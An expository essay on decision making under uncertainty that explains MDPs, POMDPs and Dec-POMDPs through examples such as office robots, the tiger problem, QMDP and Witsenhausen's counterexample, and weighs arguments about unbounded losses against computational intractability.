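# Whether robust decision making requires explicit models of uncertainty

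## The kinds of uncertainty an agent faces, and what it means to model them

Decision making under uncertainty is the study of how an agent, meaning any person, robot or program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, should choose when it cannot be sure of the facts or of the consequences. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research, control engineering and economics disagree about how much of the uncertainty a designer has to write down. In *Interactive Learning and Decision Making* (2018), the computer scientist Frans Oliehoek argues that ignoring uncertainty can lead to arbitrarily poor behaviour, so an effective method has to start from a framework that can represent what the agent does not know. Some of his colleagues avoid such frameworks as intractable, but he attributes the difficulty to the problem rather than the model. In *The Parametric Cost Function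 Approximation* (2022), the operations researchers Powell and Ghadimi argue that the common industrial practice of planning on a single set of estimates can handle uncertainty well if suitably adjusted. For example, airlines schedule crews on estimated flight times, and grid operators plan on a single forecast of wind and demand.

### Outcomes, states and other agents

*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes a team of robots that clears rubbish from an office building. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can needs more than one. Large cans fill faster because more people use them. Each robot has a battery that drains with the distance it travels and the weight it carries, and it must reach a charging station before the battery runs out. The robots sense only what is near them. They communicate sparingly, since constant messages would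 waste energy and could overload the office network. Their common goal is to remove as much rubbish as possible in a given time.

Outcome uncertainty is not knowing which of several possible effects an action will have. A robot driving down a corridor cannot predict exactly how much charge the trip will use. It also cannot predict exactly how far it will get, because its wheels slip by different amounts on different floors. Oliehoek and Amato assume that the designer can list the possible effects and assign a probability to each. They also treat the arrival of rubbish as random, since predicting it exactly would require a perfect model of everyone in the building.

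An agent faces state uncertainty when it does not know the present state of the world because its sensors are noisy or limited. Noise produces wrong readings. Limited range means that, from the far end of the floor, a full can and an empty one give the same reading, although they call for different actions. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing. A robot that keeps track of what it has done and seen can estimate what it cannot see now.

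Agent uncertainty is uncertainty about what other decision makers will do. It is obvious among rivals, who may hide information or mislead, but the robots face it too, even though they share a goal. Suppose one robot finds a large can full. Waiting beside it makes sense only if a partner comes, but the partner is out of range and may have seen nothing that would send it there. Free and instant communication would remove this uncertainty, but state uncertainty would remain, because the robots' combined readings generally would not show which cans are full. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Collaboration* (Oliehoek and Visser, 2010) had already drawn the same distinctions for emergency services after an earthquake, where a crew scouting for unreported fires cannot fight the known ones at the same time.

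### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are correct. Model uncertainty is not knowing whether the agent's description of how the world works is correct. Somebody has to estimate how fast the office cans fill, perhaps from a few weeks of records, and the estimate may be wrong.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A car pushed many times with the same force will not reach the same speed each time, and no realistic amount of measurement removes this aleatoric uncertainty. If engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and better scales would reduce it. Badings and colleagues argue that, without further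 information, the engineers have no reason to treat one mass in that range as more likely than another. The distinction matters in practice because, as they note, the best policy for a model is usually very sensitive to small errors in the model's probabilities.

A model can also have the wrong form. Powell's *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* describes a controller that fights flu with vaccinations. The spread of the disease depends on cold weather over the current and two previous periods, but the controller does not know this and predicts new cases from past counts. Its model leaves out temperature and misjudges the effect of the vaccinations, yet it may fit the available data well enough that no statistical test rejects it.

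Deep uncertainty means that the probabilities, the model or the value of outcomes are unknown or disputed. Oliehoek and Amato grant that probability theory requires a number for every outcome, such as 1/6 for each face of a die, and is hard to apply where nobody has the numbers. Some theorists therefore use sets of probabilities instead of single ones. *Modeling uncertainty*, an undated guide on Powell's website, lists twelve kinds of uncertainty, including disagreement over goals and changes in the wider environment, from the climate to politics. The robots would face deep uncertainty if the building's managers could not agree how many overflowing cans are as bad as one stranded robot, or if nobody could say what the building will be used for in two years.

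### From the MDP to the Dec-POMDP

The basic formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which outcomes are uncertain but the agent always sees the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple:

(S, A, T, R)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counted for less. For a single robot with perfect sensors, S would contain every combination of position, battery level and rubbish in the cans,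 and T would include the probabilities of wheel slip and of new rubbish.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the perfect sensors. Its tuple has two more parts:

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, extends this to a team with one shared reward:

(D, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b₀)

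D is the set of agents, h is the number of steps they will act for, and b₀ is the probabilities of the possible starting states. A now contains joint actions, each made up of one action per agent, and Ω contains joint observations.

Agent uncertainty comes from a rule about how to read the nine components, rather than from any one of them. Each agent receives only its own part of the joint observation and must choose its own part of the joint action from that. If the robots could broadcast everything they saw, instantly and without penalty, the tuple would stay the same, but the problem would reduce to an ordinary POMDP with a single central controller.

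| Kind of uncertainty | MDP | POMDP | Dec-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | T | T | T |
| State | absent | O and the starting probabilities | O and b₀ |
| Agent | absent | absent, unless other agents count as part of the environment | the division of actions and observations among agents |
| Model | absent | only as an extra hidden part of the state | only as an extra hidden part of the state |
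| Deep | absent | absent | absent |

A standard POMDP assumes that T and O are known, an assumption Powell criticizes. A designer who is uncertain about the model can enlarge the state. For example, if the robots might be in a busy building or a quiet one, the designer can add a hidden variable for the type of building, which turns uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about the state. Badings and colleagues note that this works for any finite list of candidate MDPs that share the same states and actions. The designer can also leave entries of the tuple unspecified and let the agent learn by acting, which is how Oliehoek describes reinforcement learning. He adds that writing the problem in this form does not require the learner to reconstruct the hidden states.

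### Beliefs and the tiger problem

An agent in a POMDP cannot look up the state, so it works from a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given what it has done and seen. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the state of the world after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the agent can recognise only the third, its goal. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. The agent starts with equal belief in squares one, two and four. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 10%, 45%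 and 45%. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. If it had started in square two, it would very probably have reached the goal by now, so it is most likely in square four, against the east wall.

Once an agent has computed its belief this way, knowing more about its history would not help it work out where it is or choose its next action. The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their main illustration, shows most clearly how the belief affects that choice. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Both arrangements are equally likely. The agent earns 10 points if it opens the reward door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen, and it will hear the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game starts again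 with the tiger behind a random door.

Suppose the first sound comes from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the factor O matters, and the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. A sound from the right would have cancelled the first and returned it to 0.5.

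If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns an average of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 points. Opening a door without listening, when p = 0.5, earns an average of −45. The average rises to −6.5 after one sound and about +6.7 after two matching sounds, not counting the penalty for listening. An agent that treated the most likely state as certain would open a door after one sound. It would be right 85% of the time but still lose points on average.

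Listening doesn't change what is behind the doors, so it is useful only for improving the choice that follows. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, meaning the improvement in expected results from learning something before acting. A POMDP planner doesn't have to treat it separately, because it compares listening and opening a door by their expected reward.

For a game that goes on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy, which is to listen until the tiger has sounded twice more on one side than on the other and then open the opposite door. With the numbers above, this takes about 2.7 sounds on average, and each opened door earns about 4 points after subtracting the points lost by listening. Waiting for a lead of three would earn about 5.2 points per door, but each round would take longer, so the average per step would fall from about 1.08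 points to 0.98.

A second agent makes the game harder in a way that more accurate hearing would not fix. In the two-agent version that Oliehoek and Amato describe, the pair earns 20 points if both open the reward door together and loses 100 if they open different doors. Each agent hears only its own sounds, so one that has heard the tiger twice on the left still has to guess whether its partner has heard the same and is ready to act. It also cannot tell whether its partner has already opened a door and restarted the game.

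### Where the modelling happens

An agent that follows the lead-of-two rule needs a counter but no stored probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues show that many policies reduce in this way to a small graph, in which the agent keeps its place and moves along an arrow after each observation. The designer used the probabilities to compute the rule, and they determine how large a lead it requires. If the listener is right only 65% of the time, the agent must wait for a lead of five. An explicit model of uncertainty is a stated representation of what is unknown that is used in choosing actions. Whether this agent has one is ambiguous, because the designer had such a model when computing the rule but the agent does not have one as it acts.

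Designers can model uncertainty in the statement of the problem, in the simulator on which they test a policy, or inside the agent as it acts. Much of the dispute depends on which of the three someone means by "modeling uncertainty."

Oliehoek's argument is mainly about how to state the problem. He presents the POMDP and related models as a consequence of taking uncertainty seriously, and says explicitly that they do not require a particular solution method, so approximations and heuristics can still be used. Even the planning methods of his own field often leave the agents little to compute. In the scheme that Oliehoek and Visser describe, one central computer calculates a joint plan in advance, and the agents only carry it out.

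Powell and Ghadimi model uncertainty in the simulator rather than in the policy. They look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost in an uncertain world, a problem statement that Oliehoek could accept. Their policy, however, plans on a single forecast and uses adjustable parameters to add some caution. A driver does this by taking the route with the shortest estimated time and leaving early, and a grid operator does it by holding generating capacity in reserve. The designer tries different parameter values in a simulator that contains the uncertainty, in whatever detail the designer chooses to program, and keeps the values that do best. One of the office robots might have the rule "go and charge when the battery falls to θ per cent". The designer would choose θ over thousands of simulated shifts on slippery floors, and the robot itself would store only that number.

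This lets the robot make decisions with little computation in the field, but it requires serious work beforehand. It also depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated floors are less slippery than the real ones, θ will be too low, and nothing in the robot's rule will correct it. The designer can tune a policy in the real world instead, but *Modeling uncertainty* warns that this is very slow and that the designer has to accept the mistakes made along the way.

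A model inside the running agent requires more computation at each decision. The agent may update a belief after every observation, or plan each step against a sample of possible futures. Powell and Ghadimi object to the sampling approach because the resulting planning problems are hard to solve and usually rely on a small sample and a simplified sequence of decisions. In return for the extra computation, the agent can respond to its own ignorance, for example by going to look at a can before it calls for help. It can do this only if its estimate of the uncertainty affects its choice of action. Oliehoek and Amato explain that a classical control system typically has one component that estimates the state from noisy measurements and another that acts on the estimate as if it were exact. The choice of action then ignores anything the estimator has computed about its own likely error.

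On this reading, Oliehoek and Powell are closer than they first appear. Both want the uncertainty written down before anyone designs a policy, an approach Powell calls "model first, then solve". They differ over how much of the uncertainty the agent itself should represent, but they disagree more sharply with anyone who would leave it out of all three places.

### "Robust" and "arbitrarily poor"

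"Robust" has a strict sense and a loose one. Badings and colleagues use the strict sense, in which the designer specifies a set ℳ of models that might be true and looks for the policy π whose worst expected return G over that set is as high as possible:

max over π of (min over M in ℳ of E[G])

A policy is robust in the loose sense if it still performs acceptably when the world differs from the designer's best guess. The strict definition already includes an explicit model of uncertainty, the set ℳ, so whether robust decisions require such a model is an open question only for the loose sense.

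"Arbitrarily poor" describes regret, the difference between the result obtained and the best result that was available. It means that for any figure, however large, there is some problem in which a policy that ignores uncertainty falls short of the best policy by more than that. Suppose the penalty for meeting the tiger in the tiger problem is M points instead of 100. An agent that trusts a single sound then expects 8.5 − 0.15M from opening the door, which is −141.5 when M is 1,000 and keeps falling as M grows. An agent that tracks its belief can protect itself by listening for a few more sounds, at 1 point each. But ignoring uncertainty does not lead to large regret in every problem. With a penalty of only 10 points, opening the door after one sound is worth +7.

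## The case for modelling uncertainty: losses without limit when it is ignored

Oliehoek asserts without proof that ignoring uncertainty can lead to arbitrarily poor behaviour, but proofs are easy to find. For outcome, state and agent uncertainty, there are simple problems in which an agent replaces something it does not know with an assumption, picks the best action under that assumption, and falls short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. Some of these problems come from reinforcement learning and control theory, where researchers had hoped for better from their own methods.

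### An unlikely accident

Suppose one of the office robots can reach a full can by a shortcut past an open stairwell. The trip pays 10 points with probability 0.99. Otherwise the robot slips down the stairs and loses L points. A safe route always pays 8. A planner that assumes the likeliest outcome compares 10 with 8 and takes the shortcut, whatever the value of L. The shortcut's true average is

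0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × L = 9.9 − 0.01L

so compared with the safe route the planner gives up

8 − (9.9 − 0.01L) = 0.01L − 1.9

If L is below 190, this is negative, so the shortcut is the better route and the assumption does no harm. If L is 1,000, the planner gives up 8.1 points per trip, which is more than the safe route is worth. If L is 100,000, it gives up about 998 points per trip.

The planner's prediction is right 99 times in 100, so checking its forecasts against events would not reveal much wrong with it. But the planner leaves the unlikely outcome out of its calculation, and so leaves out L too. Over 100 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 63%. Learning from experience might not help either, since 50 trips have a 60% chance of passing without a fall, and nothing in such a record would teach a policy to avoid the stairs.

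The robot could choose well by storing only the average payoff of each route and picking the route with the higher average. But whoever computes those averages needs both the 1% and L.

### Two rooms that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that state uncertainty can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, even if the agent confuses just two states. This refuted the general hope at the time that learning algorithms with a good theory in MDPs, where the agent sees the state, would get only gradually worse as the sensors revealed less.

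Their example has two states and two actions, and the agent observes the same thing in both states. The agent could be a robot that moves between two rooms that look alike. The only door is on the left in the first room and on the right in the second. Going through the door earns R points and takes the robot to the other room. Turning the wrong way loses R points and leaves the robot where it was. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

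A robot that could tell the rooms apart would earn R at every step, for a total of

R + γR + γ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − γ)

Now take a robot with no memory that always responds to the same observation in the same way. It has to turn in the same direction every time. At best it goes through the door once and then turns into the wall for ever:

R − γR − γ²R − … = R − γR ÷ (1 − γ)

Subtracting the second total from the first gives a loss of 2γR ÷ (1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot that sees the state earns 10, the best fixed action earns −8, and the loss is 18.

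Two other policies do much better without seeing the state. A robot that flips a coin at each step earns 0 on average. A robot that alternates between left and right makes at most one mistake, on its first step.

| Policy | Total if the first turn is right | Total if the first turn is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | 10 | does not arise |
| Always turns the same way | −8 | −10 |
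| Flips a coin each time | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Alternates left and right | 10 | 8 |

If the columns refer to the room the coin-flipper starts in, its average is 0 from either room.

If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, alternating earns 9 on average and a fixed action earns −9. So hidden state accounts for only 1 of the 19 points the fixed action loses, and the lack of memory accounts for the other 18. The alternating robot has to remember only its last turn and stores no probabilities.

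The example is awkward to use as an argument for beliefs, because Singh and colleagues recommended searching for good randomised policies without memory instead. They complained that methods for estimating the state need a lot of computation and data, and usually assume that the designer knows how many states there are. Yet their own example shows that the policies they recommended can also fall arbitrarily far short of an agent that sees the state.

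Still, a robot with a belief would also alternate. It starts with even odds on the two rooms. Once it has turned left, it must be in the second room, because either it has just gone through the door or it was there already. It is now certain where it is, and it should turn right. The designer can leave the belief out of the robot only because someone has worked through this reasoning or found the result by trial and error. If the door led back into the same room, an alternating robot would be wrong every other time.

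### The other driver

Two cars reach a junction together. A driver who goes first gains 10 points if the other yields, which has a probability of 0.9, and loses L points otherwise. Waiting gains 5 points. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome, that the other driver yields, goes first. The true average for going first is 9 − 0.1L points, which is 0.1L − 4 points less than for waiting. The planner therefore loses by going first whenever L is above 40, and with L = 1,000 it loses an average of 96 points compared with waiting.

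The arithmetic is the same as for the stairwell, but here the other car can also plan. If it runs the same planner, it also assumes that its opponent will yield, so both cars go and are certain to crash. The figure of 0.9 came from drivers who sometimes gave way, and it no longer describes either car at the junction. A designer who assigns fixed odds to the other driver's behaviour would miss this.

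The cars have different goals, but agent uncertainty can also cause significant losses for a team with a single goal. The classic example is a control engineering problem with only two decisions.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

A linear controller's action is proportional to what it observes, plus a constant. Engineers like such controllers because they are simple to compute and analyse. They are also the best possible when the system responds linearly, the noise follows a normal distribution, losses grow with the square of the error, and a single controller remembers everything it has seen. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) disproved the conjecture that linear controllers remain the best possible without the last condition.

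His problem begins with a random number x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, giving x₁ = x₀ + u₁, but it pays k²u₁² for the shift. The second controller can act for free, but it sees x₁ only through noise with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses u₂ to cancel x₁ as nearly as it can. Together they want to minimise

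E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²]

If the second controller knew x₀, the cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could set u₂ = x₀. The whole cost therefore arises because the second controller does not know what the first has observed.

Suppose k is small and σ = 1/k, so x₀ is typically large, but shifting it by a given amount adds little to the cost. A linear pair has two sensible options. The first controller can cancel x₀ completely, at an average cost of k²σ² = 1, or it can leave x₀ alone, in which case noise makes the second controller's error cost just under 1. Mixing the two barely helps, and the best linear pair costs 1 − k².

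Witsenhausen's alternative is for the first controller to move x₀ to +σ if it is positive and to −σ if it is negative. The distance between these two points is large compared with the noise, so the second controller can almost always identify the right one, and its error is close to zero. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the first controller's shifts. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the values that later researchers have treated as the standard case, this loss is 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.404, compared with 0.96 for the best linear pair.

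Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025) explain in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* that the first controller's shift has to both control the state and transmit information about it. A linear controller can scale the signal but cannot round it to values that are easy to tell apart.

Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that strategies of this kind, with more than two points, can beat the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose the first controller rounds x₀ to the nearest of many points spaced 10 apart, with k = 0.01 and σ = 100. The average squared shift is about 100/12, which adds about 0.0008 to the loss after multiplying by k². The second controller mistakes one point for the next only when the noise exceeds 5 standard deviations, so its errors add less than 0.0001. The total loss is about 0.0009, while the best linear pair loses 0.9999, over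 1,000 times as much. As k shrinks further, the spacing can grow slowly enough that the total goes to zero, while the linear loss stays near 1. Park and Sahai (2013) found the same unbounded factor in systems that two controllers run indefinitely.

It isn't obvious that linear controllers ignore uncertainty, since the designer of the best linear pair knows σ and the noise level and tunes both controllers to them. The designer's mistake is to use linear policies, which are right for a single controller with perfect memory, when there are two controllers. The counterexample therefore supports Oliehoek less directly than the junction does, but it shows that a designer can have all the probabilities right and still lose by overlooking what each controller knows.

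The loss also depends on the parameter values and on the goal. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved exactly when linear strategies are best. If σ is at most ½, they are best for every k. For larger σ, they are best only if k reaches a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. The threshold is about 1.57 when σ = 1 and 1.98 when σ = 5. Below it, some nonlinear strategy is better, though perhaps only slightly. The theorem shows that linear control is best when σ² = 10 and k is above about 1.95, which contradicts the conclusion Zhao and colleagues drew from simulations that linear control always loses at that value of σ².

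Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, kept the same system but minimised the worst ratio of error size to disturbance size instead of the average cost. Linear strategies are then optimal for all values of the constants. His proof uses a disturbance in which the noise exactly cancels x₁, so the second controller observes zero and no signalling scheme can help it. Such a coincidence hardly affects an average but is decisive under a worst-case goal. An engineer who wants robustness in this strict sense therefore has no reason to give up the linear controller.

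### Information that looks worthless

Besides choosing badly with the information it has, an agent can fail to get information it needs. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in general every action both changes the world and informs the agent. For example, stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and driving into a wall teaches it that it has reached a dead end.

More information never makes an optimal decision maker worse off, because it can always ignore what it learns. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) states this as a theorem and adds that in practice the question is whether the improvement is worth its costs and risks. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) gives the rule that an agent should gather information when doing so has a higher expected future reward than the alternatives.

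An agent can track its belief perfectly and still get this comparison wrong. QMDP, a method that Littman and others introduced in 1995, shows how. The designer first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The running agent then weights these values by its current belief b and takes the action with the highest score:

score of a = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

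The agent therefore accounts for its current uncertainty but plans as if all of it will vanish after the next step. If that were true, giving up reward to gain information would be pointless. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes the result as a separation of inference from decision making, in which the agent reduces its uncertainty only by accident.

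In the standard tiger problem, this does no harm. QMDP assigns every action the same value from the next step on, so only the immediate rewards differ. The last column below shows a new action, "wait", which carries no penalty and gives the agent no information.

| Probability of the likelier tiger position | Open the better door | Listen | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no sounds yet) | −45 | −1 | 0 |
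| 0.85 (a lead of one sound) | −6.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.97 (a lead of two sounds) | +6.7 | −1 | 0 |

Without the last column, the agent listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, and then opens a door. This happens to be the optimal policy. The agent listens because listening loses the least reward while it waits for the tiger's position to become clear, which it expects to happen at any moment.

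With the last column, it waits. Waiting brings no information, so its belief stays at 0.5, the scores stay the same, and it keeps waiting forever. It earns nothing, while the optimal policy earns about 1.08 points per step, so the loss grows without limit. Adding an action that the optimal policy never uses is enough to cause this, even if no rewards grow. Reducing the penalty for listening would not help unless the penalty fell to zero.

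Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) ran a similar test in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*. Waiting loses 1 point, listening loses 2, and the doors are worth +10 and −10. The game ends when a door opens or after three steps, and each step of delay reduces rewards by 5%. QMDP scores waiting at 8.5, because it assumes the tiger's location will be known on the next step, when opening the right door would add 9.5. It scores listening at 7.5. The true values are 3.42 for waiting and 4.65 for listening.

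They were mainly interested in planners that simulate possible futures, and found that one makes the same mistake, though nobody designed it to. The planner samples possible states, simulates an observation from each, and groups together the states that produced the same observation. If observations are continuous, like a reading on a dial, no two simulated ones are identical. Each group then contains a single state, and from the second step on the planner acts as if the state were known. More simulations do not help, and its estimates converge to the QMDP values. Lim and colleagues fixed this by keeping every sampled state in every group and weighting it by how well it explains the observation. They proved that the weighted version gets arbitrarily close to the optimal policy given enough computation, though it is too slow for anything but toy problems.

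The faulty planner had a complete and correct model of the uncertainty. A designer who gives a solver a POMDP has therefore not necessarily dealt with state uncertainty. Even sound planners can have a milder form of this problem when time is short. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, they tend to run few simulations of information-gathering actions, whose rewards arrive late, and so they estimate the value of those actions poorly.

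### What "arbitrarily" proves

Some of these losses are unlimited only because rewards can be scaled up without limit. If a policy falls short of the best one by one point in some problem, multiplying all the rewards by a million makes it fall short by a million points, though the decision is the same. The loss in the two-room example grows with R in this way. By the same test, the approximations and heuristics that Oliehoek recommends for large POMDPs are also arbitrarily poor, since they are not always optimal. If rewards are limited to the range from −R to R, no policy can lose more than 2R ÷ (1 − γ).

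A fairer measure is the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results. The two-room example is still severe on this measure, since possible totals run from −10 to 10 and the fixed action loses 18 of those 20 points. The stairwell looks much milder. As L grows, the loss approaches but never exceeds 1% of the range, because the event the planner neglected has a probability of 1%. At the junction the limit is 10%. But these percentages are reassuring only if L itself is tolerable. In the stairwell, L grows while the reward for taking the shortcut stays at 10, and many real risks similarly combine a small, frequent gain with a rare disaster.

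In Witsenhausen's problem, by contrast, the ratio of the best linear cost to the lowest possible cost has no limit, but the difference between them never exceeds 1, the variance of the noise. A linear pair can always achieve a cost of 1 by leaving x₀ alone and using the second controller's reading as its estimate of the state. The ratio grows because the lowest possible cost approaches zero, and multiplying all costs by the same number doesn't change it. Whether an engineer should worry about a cost of 0.9999 when 0.0009 was possible depends on what a unit of cost represents.

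What I take to be the more serious defect in methods such as QMDP is that effort does not cure them.

A faster computer helps a planner that runs too few simulations, but not an agent that assumes the most likely outcome will happen or that the tiger's location is about to be revealed. Such an agent will repeat its mistake however long it computes, because its assumption removes the uncertainty it would need to account for.

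None of these results shows how often ignoring uncertainty leads to large losses. They show that such problems exist, but researchers designed most of the examples to produce those losses. Lim and colleagues say that their tiger game is too small to have practical significance. In their course slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto note that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information, but that it can work surprisingly well in many cases. One reason is that an agent often gets information without acting to gain it. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) introduced a planner that can choose actions that give up some reward to gain information, which several earlier planners could not do in continuous problems. An older planner beat it in the paper's most realistic test, driving on a multilane road, because a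 car learns enough about the other drivers just by travelling among them. An engineer could therefore accept all the proofs and still expect to lose little on the problem at hand.

Oliehoek's conclusion also goes further than the proofs. They show that particular ways of ignoring uncertainty fail, not that the agent has to represent it. A robot in the two rooms can alternate, and a robot near the stairwell can follow a rule never to go there. For their two-controller systems, Park and Sahai found simple nonlinear strategies whose cost stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

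Ignoring the stairwell is safe for the robot if L is below 190 and ruinous if L is large enough. That threshold comes from the 1% chance of a fall, so the designer has to estimate that chance to know whether the robot can safely ignore it.

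## The objection that models of uncertainty are intractable

A designer who has estimated the chance of a fall still has to compute a policy from it. For most models of uncertainty this is intractable, meaning that in the worst case the computation grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Oliehoek finds it understandable that many researchers avoid POMDPs for this reason. The strongest form of their objection is that an agent cannot use a model nobody can solve, and that solving it approximately is not enough. A POMDP is attractive because its best policy protects the agent against large losses. Without a guarantee, the designer cannot tell whether an approximate policy does the same.

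Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, supported this objection with theorems showing that an algorithm for POMDPs can be fast or can guarantee a good policy, but that probably no algorithm does both on every problem. They advised developers not to waste time looking for one, and suggested that testing algorithms on examples may be the best way to judge them. Engineers already judge methods that leave out uncertainty this way, so a POMDP planner seems to start with no advantage over those methods.

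### How hard each model is to solve

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues explain the relevant classes in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. The problems in these classes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether some policy earns an expected reward of at least K.

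- P: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n².
- NP: a computer can check a correct guess at the solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: a computer can find the answer in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ.
- NEXP: a computer can check a correct guess in exponential time.

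Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but not that it is smaller than NP or PSPACE, although most of them believe it is smaller than both. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Find the best policy | Polynomial time |
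| POMDP with a fixed number of steps | Decide whether some policy earns at least K | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP without a time limit, later rewards discounted | Decide whether some policy earns at least K | Undecidable |
| POMDP without a time limit, later rewards discounted | Approximate the best expected reward | Computable, but often slow |
| POMDP without a time limit or discounting | Approximate the best chance of ever reaching a goal | Impossible in general |
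| Dec-POMDP with fewer steps than states | Decide whether some joint policy earns at least K | NEXP-complete |

An MDP is easy to solve because the best action depends only on the current state and the time. The designer can start at the last step and work backwards, storing the best action for each state. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), solving a problem with at most K states, K actions and K steps takes time proportional to K⁴. For K = 100, that is about 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

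In a POMDP, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can reuse memory by examining the possible futures one branch at a time, but nobody knows how to avoid examining exponentially many branches in the worst case.

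They also showed that some POMDPs most likely have no optimal policy that is both short enough to store and quick enough to run, even if the designer has unlimited time to prepare it. So a designer probably can't always do all the hard computation beforehand and give the robot a simple rule. This does work in the tiger problem, where the optimal policy needs only a counter.

When plans have no time limit, the problem can be impossible to solve, not just slow. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a theorem by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate a POMDP's best chance of eventually reaching a goal, even to within one third. A longer plan might always do better, and designers have no general test for when to stop looking.

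Discounting removes much of this difficulty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step of delay reduces them by 5%, everything after the first 104 steps adds less than 0.1 to the total. A designer who can tolerate that error can ignore the later steps and solve a finite problem. The exact question remains undecidable, because the best total reward might lie so close to K that no finite calculation can separate them. Few engineers need to answer that question, so undecidability is a weaker objection to POMDPs than it sounds, although the finite problem may still take far too long to solve.

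### Counting the plans of a team

Solving a Dec-POMDP is provably intractable, because the problem is NEXP-hard and P is known to be smaller than NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues proved this hardness with only two agents, and their result holds even if the agents' combined observations reveal the state exactly. Each agent's uncertainty about what the other has observed is therefore enough to make the problem intractable.

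The proof uses the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each of two agents learns the location of one square, but not its partner's, and names a tile for it. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board and both answer from it. Twenty binary digits can specify a board about a million squares wide, so a very short problem description can require a plan with a trillion entries.

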